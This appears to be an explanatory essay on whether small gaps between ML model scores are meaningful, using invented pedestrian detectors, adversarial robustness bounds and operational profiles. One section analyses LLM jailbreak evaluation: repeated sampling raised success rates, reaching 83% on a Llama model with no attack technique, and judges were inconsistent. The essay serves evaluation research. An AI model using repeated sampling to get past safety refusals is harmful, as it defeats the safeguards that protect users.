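The seed also matters if the supplier picked its best run. Suppose A is the best of ten equally good runs, chosen on the carmaker's own clips, and any two of the runs disagree as often as A and B do. The clustered standard error of 2.15 points for a difference corresponds to about 1.5 points of noise per run, and the best of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Luck alone would then raise A's score by about 2.3 points, most of its lead over B. Published results are also sometimes selected this way. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) discloses that its main results for one method on MNIST were the best of ten seeds, because the researchers had tuned the settings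 on that seed.

Unequal tuning can also create a gap. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a training method called SABR had a published certified accuracy of 20.5%, against 17.9% for the older CROWN-IBP. After Mao and colleagues tuned both, SABR averaged 21.1% over three seeds and CROWN-IBP averaged 21.7%. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, also found older methods more competitive than their published scores suggested. They compared tuning on the test set, which is common in this field, with tuning on separate images. The test-set results were better every time, which means published scores overstate performance on new images.

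The carmaker should therefore ask each supplier how many runs it trained, how it chose among them, and whether it had seen the test clips. If a supplier had seen them, the carmaker should test both finalists on new clips.

### Upper and lower bounds on performance under attack

A and B faced no attacks, but for adversarial accuracy the strength of the attack is an additional source of error, and it acts in one direction. Attacks can miss harmful alterations, which makes the measured score an upper bound, while verifiers can miss proofs, which makes the certified score a lower one. On a given test set, then,

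$$\text{certified robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{measured adversarial accuracy}.$$

The gap between the bounds varies widely. For a network trained on MNIST with a method called TAPS, Mao and colleagues report 98.52% certified accuracy and 98.58% accuracy under attack, so the true figure is known to within 0.06 percentage points. An adversarially trained network, which was trained on attacked images, scored higher under attack, at 98.97%. But the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each, so the network's lower bound is practically zero.

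The same bounds limit the difference between two models. If model 1's true accuracy lies between $L_1$ and $U_1$, and model 2's between $L_2$ and $U_2$, then

$$L_1-U_2 \;\le\; \text{true difference} \;\le\; U_1-L_2.$$

On CIFAR-10, with alterations of up to two colour steps, the bounds are 64.4% and 67.7% for a method called MTL-IBP and 61.3% and 62.6% for TAPS. MTL-IBP is therefore better than TAPS by between 1.8 and 6.4 points on these test images, and no future attack could change that. A third method, STAPS, has bounds of 64.2% and 66.1%. MTL-IBP's measured lead over STAPS is 1.6 points, but the true difference could be anything from −1.7 to 3.5 points.

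The adversarially trained network scored 72.4% under attack, almost five points more than MTL-IBP, but it has no useful lower bound. A stronger attack could in principle erase its lead. This is unlikely because networks of this type have held up well against strong attacks for years, but the evidence for the lead is still that the attacks tried so far have failed. A buyer who needs a guarantee would choose MTL-IBP, while one who wants the highest estimated robustness might choose the adversarially trained network.

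Lower bounds are reliable only if the verification software is correct. Mao and colleagues found that two leading verifiers gave different verdicts on only 15 of 10,000 images, but both could still make the same errors. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, mentions a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verifiers. Le and Cao cite another benchmark, aimed at rounding errors, on which 3% of verdicts were wrong.

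### Gradient masking and stronger attacks

Most strong attacks on image models use the gradient, which indicates how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In some models, the computed gradient is zero, wrong or random even though harmful alterations exist, a problem called gradient masking. The attack then fails to find those alterations, and the model's robustness score is too high.

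Gradient masking, where a model's gradients are of little use to an attack, can arise unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested models that read marks on ballots. Some were so confident that the computer rounded their outputs to exactly 0 and 1, which made the gradient zero. An attack with a different objective overcame this problem and showed that the models weren't secure. Two warning signs of masking are that accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the tester allows larger alterations, and that an attack that ignores gradients does better than one that uses them.

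AutoAttack, the fixed suite behind the RobustBench leaderboard, includes an attack that needs no gradients, partly to catch such cases. According to Talluri, its designers used it to re-test more than 50 defended models and got lower accuracies for all but one, often by more than ten points. A fixed suite is good for comparisons because it treats every model alike, but it can't adapt to how a particular defence works, as an adaptive attack designed for that defence can. A later general-purpose attack also found more failures than AutoAttack in 16 of 20 models.

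A stronger attack can lower a score substantially, as it did for diffusion purification. This defence uses an image generator to add random noise to each image and then remove it, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. The original paper used AutoAttack and reported 70.64% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the added noise makes the gradient different each time, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a later evaluation that accounted for this found an accuracy of about 46.84%. Compared with a conventional defence with a reliable 60%, purification would have looked almost 11 points better in the first evaluation and 13 points worse in the second.

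*TARO* (2026) reports results for an even newer attack, which makes smooth, natural-looking changes instead of keeping each pixel within a limit. Two standard versions of purification both scored 0.0% against it, so this test doesn't show any difference that a weaker attack might have shown between them. The attack uses a different threat model, so the 0.0% doesn't replace the 46.84%. The defence that *TARO* proposes did much better, but it was tested by its own inventors, and purification has looked good in such tests before.

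A stronger attack can also confirm a gap or widen it. *Keep It Real* (2025) compared defences that compress an image before classifying it. One did well against attacks that used its own gradients but collapsed under adaptive attacks, while another lost little robustness.

Smaller changes in the procedure matter when the gap between scores is small. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used 40 attack steps instead of the usual 100 and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks to save computing time. Its scores came out about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. This doesn't bias comparisons among models tested the same way, but it would favour any of them over a model whose score came from the leaderboard. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists unequal computing budgets and unverified attack code among the common sources of bias.

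Evaluators should try equally hard to break both models before a three-point gap in adversarial accuracy influences a decision. Further attacks can only lower a measured score, so a team that spends a month attacking one model and an afternoon attacking the other will probably conclude that the second is more robust.

### When attack success rates are comparable

Testers of language models usually report an attack success rate, but the number of attempts behind it varies widely. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and both estimates are valid. In practice, this means using the same goals, the same number of attempts, judges with the same error rates, and test requests that are actually harmful.

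Their main example is a published comparison of two attacks on the language model Llama 2, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The weaker-looking attack had one answer per request in which to succeed. For the other, the researchers generated 392 answers per request and graded the most promising one. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is

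$$1-0.99^{392}\approx 0.98.$$

Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 50 answers to each request from a smaller version of the model, without using any attack technique. This succeeded on 83% of requests. The best of 17 published techniques had reached 88% on the same model, and most had stayed below 60%, although a slightly different judge scored those results.

The number of attempts an attacker gets can change which of two models is safer. Suppose model M always gives a harmful answer to 10 of 100 test requests and never to the other 90, while model N has a 3% chance of giving a harmful answer to any request, independently on each attempt. One laboratory tests N with a single attempt per request and reports 3%. Another tests M with 50 attempts, counts a request as broken if any attempt succeeds, and reports 10%. N looks seven points safer, but with 50 attempts its rate would be $1-0.97^{50}$,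 or 78%, while M's would still be 10%. N is safer only if the attacker has three attempts or fewer. The comparison should therefore use the number of attempts the real system permits, which belongs in the threat model.

Details of the test set-up can matter as much as the choice of model. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one attack on one model with several reasonable variants of message format, character filter and numerical precision. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on the variant.

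### Errors by the judge and in the labels

Somebody or something has to decide whether each attack succeeded, and for language models this judge is often another language model. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one attempt per request, the expected measured rate is

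$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true failure rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are 76% and 16% on one system and 90% and 30% on the other, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. A tester who knows both error rates for each system can recover the 50% by subtracting the FPR from the measured rate and dividing by TPR − FPR, but the judge's overall accuracy isn't enough to make this correction. When two models almost never fail, their measured rates are almost equal to the judge's FPR on each, so an FPR that is three points higher for one model produces a three-point gap by itself.

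Beyer and colleagues point out that repeated attempts make false positives more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on about 39% of requests after 50 attempts at each.

Judges do differ this much in practice. Beyer and colleagues had two common judges grade more than five million answers, and the success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which switching judges reversed the ranking of two models. An attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge built on ChatGPT. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. That is enough to reveal a judge that is badly wrong about one model,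 but not a bias of two or three points.

Test items can also be mislabeled. One widely cited set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the set's ten requests about political activities with the policy they were meant to violate, and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two harmless requests. A model that correctly answers the harmless requests gets a worse score.

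Pedestrian detectors are also judged against labels. A person draws a box around each pedestrian, and a rule counts a detection as correct if the model's box overlaps that box enough. Suppose B finds the pedestrian in 91% of the frames, just as A does, but draws looser boxes, and the rule rejects one in 30 of them. B's score would then be 88%, and the whole gap would come from the rule, even though the brake might work equally well with either box. In the invented counts, the detectors disagree on only 70 frames, so one of the carmaker's engineers can check them all in an afternoon.

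## Compare the test conditions with the conditions of use

A's 91% and B's 88% are averages over the frames that the carmaker's engineers happened to collect. If the clips had contained more fog and less darkness, both scores would have been different, and the gap between them might have been too. Filming more clips with the same mix of conditions would narrow the confidence interval, but the score would still be for the wrong conditions.

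The right mix of test conditions matches the operational profile, which is how often each condition occurs in actual use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses a classic study of nine large IBM software products to show how much these frequencies can matter. About a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A program with many faults can therefore be more reliable than one with few.

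Zhao separates tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often a system will fail. A search for faults should include hard and unusual cases, but an estimate of the failure rate has to reflect the conditions of use. Most corruption benchmarks are closer to a search for faults. ImageNet-C, for instance, gives 15 corruption types equal weight, although a car's camera is exposed to darkness every evening and to some of the other corruptions very rarely. Such a benchmark can still inform an estimate if the tester publishes a score for each condition, because a buyer can then weight the scores by how often each condition occurs in use.

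### Reweighting a score

If $S_c$ is a model's score in condition $c$, and $w_c$ is the share of encounters in use that happen in that condition, the score to expect in use is

$$S_{\text{use}}=\sum_c w_c\,S_c, \qquad \sum_c w_c = 1.$$

Suppose the carmaker's 1,000 frames consist of 250 each of noise, blur, fog and night, and that 70% of degraded encounters in use happen at night. (This is a variation on the invented example. Later sections return to the original 91% and 88%.)

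| Condition | Share of test | Share of use | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 25% | 5% | 98% | 90% | 8 |
| Blur | 25% | 15% | 96% | 91% | 5 |
| Fog | 25% | 10% | 94% | 91% | 3 |
| Night | 25% | 70% | 76% | 80% | −4 |
| Plain average | | | 91% | 88% | 3 |
| Weighted by use | | | 81.9% | 83.3% | −1.4 |

B now leads by about 1.4 points. A would miss 8% more pedestrians than B, whereas on the plain average it misses a quarter fewer.

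If noise, blur and fog keep their proportions to one another, A leads as long as night makes up less than about 55% of degraded encounters, and B leads above that. So the engineers only need to know which side of 55% their customers fall on, not their exact profile. The shares should be based on encounters rather than hours of driving, since a car may spend most of its foggy hours on motorways where nobody crosses. Footage for estimating the shares doesn't need labels, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, and simulations and expert judgement can fill some of the gaps.

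Reweighting makes the comparison less precise. With 70% of the weight on a quarter of the frames, the 1,000 frames give about as much precision as 476 frames filmed in the right proportions, even before any correction for clips. B's four-point lead at night has an unpaired interval of about −3 to 11 points, and those 250 frames come from only 12 or 13 clips. The reversal is therefore no better established than A's original lead, but the engineers can use it to decide where to film next. For a given budget, the comparison is most precise when the number of clips from each condition is proportional to the condition's weight times the spread of its paired differences. The engineers can also film extra clips of conditions where the detectors often fail, because, as Zhao notes, the estimate is still unbiased if the tester corrects for the difference in frequencies afterwards.

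Reweighting can't make up for a condition that is missing from the test. If a tenth of degraded encounters happen in snow and the engineers filmed none of those, B's overall lead could in principle be anywhere from −9 to 11 points.

Profiles also differ between customers and change over time. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) varied only the assumed mix of two kinds of test question. The estimated reliability of OpenAI's GPT-4o changed considerably because the model was much better at one kind than the other. The estimate for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 stayed fairly stable. When the profile is uncertain, a model whose scores vary less across conditions is the safer choice. In the example, that model is B, whose scores range from 80% to 91%, compared with 76% to 98% for A.

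An average can also hide an unacceptable weakness. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore keeps the weighted average separate from a minimum requirement for each critical condition. A robot fleet's average may fall below its target because routes, schedules or seasons changed, even though the robots perform as well as before in each condition. The minimum doesn't depend on how often each condition occurs. If the carmaker required 78% in every condition, A would fail at night, however rare night driving was.

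### Rankings that change with the condition

Reversals like the one between A and B are common in real tests. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that plan a car's path from camera images, first on clean images and then under nine artificial corruptions. Of the 55 pairs of models, 4 reversed their clean-image order under noise, 8 under heavy image compression, 10 under fog, 11 under rain and 17 under snow.

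Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because several models were nearly tied on clean images. Others are far too large to be explained that way. AutoVLA scored 89.5 out of 100 on clean images, half a point more than OneVL. Under snow, AutoVLA fell to 56.9, while OneVL still scored 86.1.

A buyer can calculate from the published scores how much driving in snow would justify choosing Qwen-Drive over ReCogDrive-2B. On clean images, ReCogDrive-2B scored 90.71 and Qwen-Drive 90.50 (both in the versions with reinforcement learning). Under snow, they scored 84.94 and 88.72. If all other driving were in clear conditions, Qwen-Drive would be the better choice once snow made up more than about 5% of the total. If the camera images from all other driving were heavily compressed, which hurts Qwen-Drive more, the threshold would be 38%. The 5% is rough, since ReCogDrive's score varies by up to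 0.18 points with the random seed of the evaluation alone, nearly as much as its 0.21-point lead on clean images.

Severity matters as well as type. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add snow, fog, a painted look and 11 other changes to pictures, each at five strengths, and tested more than 40 classifiers. The ranking of different architectures stayed the same at every strength of a cartoon look, but it changed with the strength of a painted look. ViT, a standard network, beat the others when the painted effect was weak and did worse than them when it was strong. An average over all strengths would hide this change. Light fog is more common than dense fog in most places, so a profile should give the frequency of each severity where possible, and not just "fog, 10%".

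### How well artificial conditions predict real ones

All of these corruptions are artificial. Engineers use them because real fog and snow are expensive to film and label. But a score in artificial fog is useful only if it predicts the score in real fog.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether scores on artificial corruptions predict scores on real ones. They used models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on, all trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken mostly in ordinary weather. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at medium severity to other Cityscapes images, and compared the models' scores on these with their scores on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across models, the average score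 on the artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with the score on the real ones (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none).

The correlations varied widely between conditions. Artificial snow predicted real snow well (0.867), even though the two look quite different to a person. Artificial fog predicted real fog poorly (0.349), and less well than the frost filter did (0.680). The brightness filter had a correlation of only 0.270 with real night scenes, which is less surprising given that it makes images lighter. The paper lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone for Cityscapes. If the correlations rest on about that many models, the 95% interval for the fog filter's correlation with real fog is roughly 0 to 0.65.

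Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. That is reasonable for telling good models from bad ones, which differ by tens of points. It doesn't follow for two models three points apart. A correlation of 0.759 leaves 42% of the variance in real scores unexplained, and each model has its own deviation from the general trend. Suppose that artificial and real scores both have a standard deviation $s$ across models and follow bell curves. If one model leads another by $d$ points on the artificial test, the probability that it is also better in real conditions is

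$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,d}{s\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right),$$

where $r$ is the correlation and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With an assumed spread of eight points, the probabilities are as follows.

| Real condition | Correlation | Lead of 3 points | Lead of 10 points | Lead of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 0.759 | 62% | 85% | 98% |
| Snow | 0.867 | 68% | 94% | over 99% |
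| Fog | 0.349 | 54% | 63% | 74% |
| Night | 0.270 | 53% | 60% | 69% |

A three-point lead in artificial fog thus predicts which system will do better in use little better than chance, even assuming no sampling error. The correlation would have to be about 0.99 for a three-point lead to give 95% confidence. Two versions of one design probably deviate from the trend in the same direction, so a buyer may be able to infer more from a gap between them than the table suggests. There is no reason to expect a shared deviation for A and B, which come from different suppliers.

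Training can weaken the relationship further. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors that look for missing people in drone images. All three found nobody in strong artificial darkness, which correctly predicted their collapse on 300 real night images, where only 2 of 759 people were found. Training the detectors on milder artificial darkness then raised the share of people they found in the strongest artificial darkness by 6 to 19 percentage points, but the gain did not carry over to the real night images. If A's supplier had trained it on the same kind of filter that the carmaker uses for testing, A could gain several points in the test without improving on the road.

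Conditions that look alike may also need separate scores. In the same study, simulated smoke and simulated dust reduced image contrast by almost the same amount, yet one detector found 39% of the people in one and 6% in the other. A profile with a single "haze" score would average over that difference.

### Why better benchmark accuracy may not carry over

Real photographs don't solve the problem if they contain misleading clues. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes work by Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo whose main example is a set of chest X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. A model that learns to detect the tube scores well on these images but misses untreated patients, the ones it should find.

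Salaudeen and Koyejo argue that it can be a warning sign when models that do better on a benchmark's familiar data also do better on its unfamiliar data. Many researchers have trusted benchmarks with this pattern, known as accuracy on the line. But if using every clue in the training data also helps on the new data, a model loses no accuracy there by relying on the wrong ones. Many of the standard image datasets they examined show the pattern, so a higher score on those datasets is poor evidence that a model would cope where a misleading clue stops working. They also warn that averaging over several datasets can hide a model's failure on one of them.

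The carmaker's clips could have the same defect. If most of the pedestrians in them were on marked crossings, a detector that had learned to associate crossings with people would score a few points higher on the clips but miss somebody stepping out between parked cars. Reweighting by weather would not reveal this, because crossings might be equally common in all weathers. The engineers would have to compare the detectors on footage of pedestrians away from crossings and of crossings without pedestrians.

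### Dividing the inputs into cells

Fog and night are broad categories, and a detector's performance may vary a lot within each. Zhao and colleagues carry the idea of an operational profile much further. They divide the whole space of possible inputs into small cells and estimate two numbers for each cell $i$: the probability $Op_i$ that the next input in use falls into it, and the probability $\lambda_i$ that the model misclassifies a random input from it. The probability of misclassifying the next input is then

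$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,\lambda_i.$$

This has the same form as the weighted score above, but uses errors instead of successes and thousands of cells instead of four conditions. It combines $\lambda_i$, which measures robustness around a point, with $Op_i$, which measures how much that robustness matters.

Their worked example has points on a square, each belonging to one of two classes. The smallest distance between points of different classes is 0.004013, if the square has sides of length 1. The method therefore divides the square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004, each of which should contain only one class. To estimate $Op_i$, it places a small smooth hump on every observed point and adds them up, so cells near many observed points get a high probability. To estimate $\lambda_i$, it draws random points in the cell and counts how many the model gets wrong. The average error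 was 0.30% with all cells weighted equally and 0.49% with cells weighted by use, because inputs were most frequent near the boundary between the classes, where the model made most of its mistakes.

The published upper confidence limit for that figure is 0.4899%, which is barely above the estimate and appears too optimistic. The table gives a variance of 0.000004, whose square root is 0.2 percentage points. With that value, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 0.88%. The published limit matches the formula only if 0.000004 is a standard deviation.

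Several assumptions are hard to check. The collected data must represent actual use, but developers often balance their datasets on purpose. Errors in the estimates for different cells must be independent. For a cell with no observed inputs, the method assumes the model's majority answer is correct, even if the model is consistently wrong there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if such cells exist.

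The greatest difficulty is the number of cells. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and splitting the range of each value in half would give about $10^{925}$ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress each image to 16 numbers, divided that smaller space, and checked only the 23,000 most frequently used cells, at nearly seven seconds per cell. They suggest using worst-case assumptions for the unchecked cells. But if the checked cells cover 99% of use and the model is counted as always wrong in the rest, the estimated error cannot fall below 1%, and two good models may differ by less than that.

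Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the method by sampling. They pick $k$ images at random from the collected data, measure the error rate in a small region around each, and compute

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the estimated frequency of images like image $i$. They applied it to an underwater robot's object detector and to a small ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs. Training on attacked images reduced the estimated error of the underwater detector. On the ground vehicle the same kind of training lowered ordinary detection performance from 0.98 to about 0.81 (1 is perfect), a loss large enough to threaten overall reliability despite the better robustness.

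This version makes the method practical but introduces new problems. Its confidence limits account only for the choice of images, not for errors in $w_i$ and $\lambda_i$. The weights also seem to count frequency twice. If the collected data represent use, common kinds of image already appear more often in the sample, and a plain average would be correct. Likewise, the carmaker doesn't need to reweight clips filmed at random during actual driving.

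For a brake, a coarser division is more practical. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, split operating conditions by features such as rain, wind and time of day. Three features with two values each give eight situations. Each situation has its own estimate of reliability and its own measure of uncertainty, which for a simple success or failure is usually

$$u=\frac{2}{n+2}$$

after $n$ observations, or 17% after ten observations and 2% after 100. The method then weights the situations by how often they occur and carries the uncertainty through to the total. An engineer can see at once which situations lack data. The price is an assumption that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, and that observations within it are interchangeable, which frames from one clip are not. Finer divisions make the first assumption more plausible but leave less data in each situation.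 Eight situations would already divide the carmaker's 50 clips into groups of about six.

### Why past frequencies don't work for attacks

Attacks become more common when a detector handles them badly, whereas fog does not. If word spreads that a printed pattern hides people from detector B, those who want to hide will print it, so its past frequency won't predict how often it will appear. For an attacker who can wait until dark, the relevant figure for detector A is its night-time 76%, whatever share of ordinary driving happens at night. Since every car of a model runs the same network, an attack that one person discovers may work on all of them.

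Zhao treats security as separate from reliability, with its own threat analysis. A low share of harmful alterations around an input is therefore reassuring only about accidents, though Dong and colleagues consider this share the more practical measure of robustness.

Records of past attacks may support a forecast for the next few months if attacks are numerous and methods change slowly. A new pedestrian-braking system has no such record, and an absence of attacks may only mean that nobody has tried.

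The carmaker can instead start from plausible threat models. Somebody might wear a printed pattern, or put stickers on a sign next to a crossing. Somebody with access to the car's software could do more damage, but wouldn't need to fool the detector, because switching off the brake is easier. The detector's adversarial accuracy therefore matters for the pattern and the stickers, but hardly at all for attacks through the software.

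The expected cost of an attack also matters. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, an attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average. Success rates of 25% and 22% mean 4 and about 4.5 attempts, a difference too small to deter an attacker. Success rates of 4% and 1% are also three points apart, but they mean 25 and 100 attempts. If each attempt required $200 of printing and street testing, the expected cost would rise from $5,000 to $20,000, which might deter a prankster. This protection is fragile because an attacker with a copy of the network can make most attempts on a computer for almost nothing, and once a pattern works, others can copy it.

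Finally, the carmaker should compare the detectors in the worst credible case, not on an average over attacks. Suppose detector P finds 85% of pedestrians near adversarial stickers and 50% of those wearing an adversarial pattern, while detector Q finds 70% and 62% (invented figures again). P is ahead on average, by 67.5% to 66%. But an attacker who can use either method will choose the pattern, because it hides more pedestrians from both detectors, and Q is 12 points better against it. If the carmaker had good reason to rule out the pattern, P would be better by 15 points.

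The comparison depends on which attacks are credible, and standard benchmarks may not test those attacks. The usual limit of eight colour steps per pixel applies to an attacker who can edit the digital image after the camera has taken it. If no plausible attacker of the brake can do that, a three-point lead under this limit should count only if tests with real stickers and printed patterns also show a lead.

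## Work out whether the errors matter within the time available

In the original invented figures, detector A finds the pedestrian in 91% of the carmaker's frames and detector B in 88%. But when a pedestrian steps into the road, the camera takes several pictures before the car has to start braking, and finding the pedestrian in one of them may be enough. The important measure is therefore how often a detector misses the pedestrian for the whole encounter, which is almost impossible to determine from the per-frame scores.

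### From missed frames to missed encounters

If the car gets five frames before braking must start, and one detection is enough, the detector fails only when it misses all five. If misses are independent, a detector that misses a share $q$ of frames fails with probability $q^5$, which is about 6 in a million for A ($0.09^5$) and 25 in a million for B ($0.12^5$).

If each detector instead sees a given pedestrian in either all five frames or none, the extra frames don't help, and the detectors miss 9% and 12% of encounters. For A, this is about 15,000 times the rate under independence, even though the per-frame score is the same. A per-frame miss rate of $q$ over these frames guarantees only that the detector misses at most a share $q$ of encounters.

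Real detectors probably fall somewhere in between. Let $b$ be the share of encounters in which a detector is blind throughout, and $s$ the share of frames it misses, independently, in all other encounters. Then

$$q = b+(1-b)\,s, \qquad P(\text{encounter missed}) = b+(1-b)\,s^5.$$

If both detectors miss every frame in 4% of encounters, their scores imply that A misses 5.2% of the remaining frames and B misses 8.3%. At these rates, five scattered misses in a row are so rare that both detectors miss 4.0% of encounters, and A's lead disappears. But if B misses every frame in 7% of encounters, its scattered misses are about as rare as A's, and A misses 4% of encounters while B misses 7%. The same three-point gap in the score can therefore mean no difference in missed encounters or a three-point difference. B could even miss fewer encounters than A, for example if A missed every frame in 8% of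 encounters and B did so in 2%.

### Why misses come in runs

A camera usually takes about 30 frames per second, and *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) notes that consecutive frames are so similar that a car need not process them all. A detector that misses a person in a dark coat in one frame may therefore miss them again in the next, because the picture has barely changed. But some misses last only a single frame, and *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) examines cases in which the detector finds the object in the frames just before and after.

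Whether misses are mostly independent or mostly repeated depends on their cause. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, give the example of a car that misjudges the position of oncoming traffic. If falling rain causes the errors, an engineer can treat them as independent. If the other car's reflective surface causes them, they will recur in every frame. Salay and colleagues therefore use a different formula for each condition to relate single-frame errors to dangerous sequences. For the brake, $q^5$ may be reasonable when falling raindrops cause the misses, but not when the cause is a dark coat or a drop that stays on the lens.

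*TRIM* (2026), which proposes a monitor for missed objects, notes that detection often worsens gradually as an object becomes more hidden or a sensor degrades, and that the planning software gets no warning. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a car approached a real stop sign at 25 mph while a person partly blocked the view. At first, none of the models detected the sign, so checking one against a similar model would not have helped.

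In *GateTrace*, He, Yu and Wong (2026) tested how much the arrangement of misses matters. They deleted half of each person's observations from recorded paths in crowd videos, then counted how many crossings of a virtual line a tracking system could still find. The system found 89.6% of the crossings when the deletions were scattered and about 22.5% when they were consecutive. Part of the difference comes from the counting software, which discards a person's last position after a gap of more than half a second.

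The misses of real detectors were also concentrated in certain encounters. Three trackers that shared a detector found 98% to 99% of crossings by clearly visible people, but only 39% to 47% of crossings by mostly hidden people. Even so, ranking the trackers by per-frame measures usually gave the same result as ranking them by the count of crossings, and the two clearly conflicted in only 3 of 56 comparisons. This is some reason to think that A is better than B in encounters too, although the comparisons come from only two crowd videos and don't show how much better.

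*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) varied the frequency and length of detection gaps separately. In its simulation, a car followed another vehicle, which randomly disappeared from the car's list of detected objects. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only until it was detected about 75% of the time. The length of the gaps mattered much more. A and B are both well above 75%, so the three-point difference between them would probably not have mattered in that simulation unless one of them had longer gaps. This may not apply to pedestrians, because a vehicle ahead stays in view for a long time, while a pedestrian may leave the car half a second to respond.

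### Which data distinguish the cases

The carmaker can start with the results it already has, provided the frames are in order and as close together as they would be in the car. It can simply count how often the frame after a miss is also a miss. If B's misses were independent, this would happen after 12% of misses. In the mixed cases above, it would happen after 39% of misses if B is blind in 4% of encounters, and after 61% if it is blind in 7%.

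A more direct method is to count the encounters in which a detector finds nothing before braking must start. Suppose a clip has 20 frames and braking must start by the end of the fifth. A detector that finds the pedestrian only in the last 15 frames scores 75% but is too late, while one that finds the pedestrian only in the first five scores 25% and may have triggered the brake in time. Salay and colleagues similarly count only errors that could be dangerous in a given situation, such as a missed object within 20 metres.

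A failure rate can change considerably depending on whether it counts frames or events. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022, *MTBF Model for AVs*) ran a laser-scanner detector on 1.4 hours of recordings and found 17 frames with a miss that could have led to a severe collision. These frames belonged to only three events, so the rate was about 12 frames per hour, or 2 events per hour. Their model counts frames, and they acknowledge that one miss of 500 frames would give the same error rate as 100 misses of five frames, despite a large practical difference. They leave the duration of errors to future work.

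Fifty clips are too few to tell A and B apart. If their blind shares are 4% and 7%, A would miss about two clips and B three or four. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the engineers would need about 250 encounters if B misses every pedestrian that A misses, and about 900 if the two detectors fail independently. Each encounter counts once, so the clustering of frames within a clip doesn't affect these figures. Recording the likely cause of every long run of misses would also help the engineers choose which kinds of encounters to film more of.

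### How tracking rules change the result

A single detection may be false, so few systems should brake hard for one. A tracker typically accepts a new object only after several detections in a row and drops it only after several misses in a row. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists some settings in use. Autoware, an open-source driving system, requires three detections and tolerates fewer than five consecutive misses. One research tracker requires four detections and drops an object only after 40 misses.

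The rule for accepting an object can matter more than the choice of detector. The table shows the share of encounters that A and B would miss with five frames under each of three rules.

| How the misses are arranged | One detection (A / B) | Any three of five (A / B) | Three in a row (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.0006% / 0.0025% | 0.6% / 1.4% | 11.1% / 15.5% |
| Both blind in 4% of encounters | 4.0% / 4.0% | 4.1% / 4.5% | 9.7% / 13.7% |
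| A blind in 4%, B in 7% | 4.0% / 7.0% | 4.1% / 7.1% | 9.7% / 12.7% |
| Each encounter wholly seen or missed | 9% / 12% | 9% / 12% | 9% / 12% |

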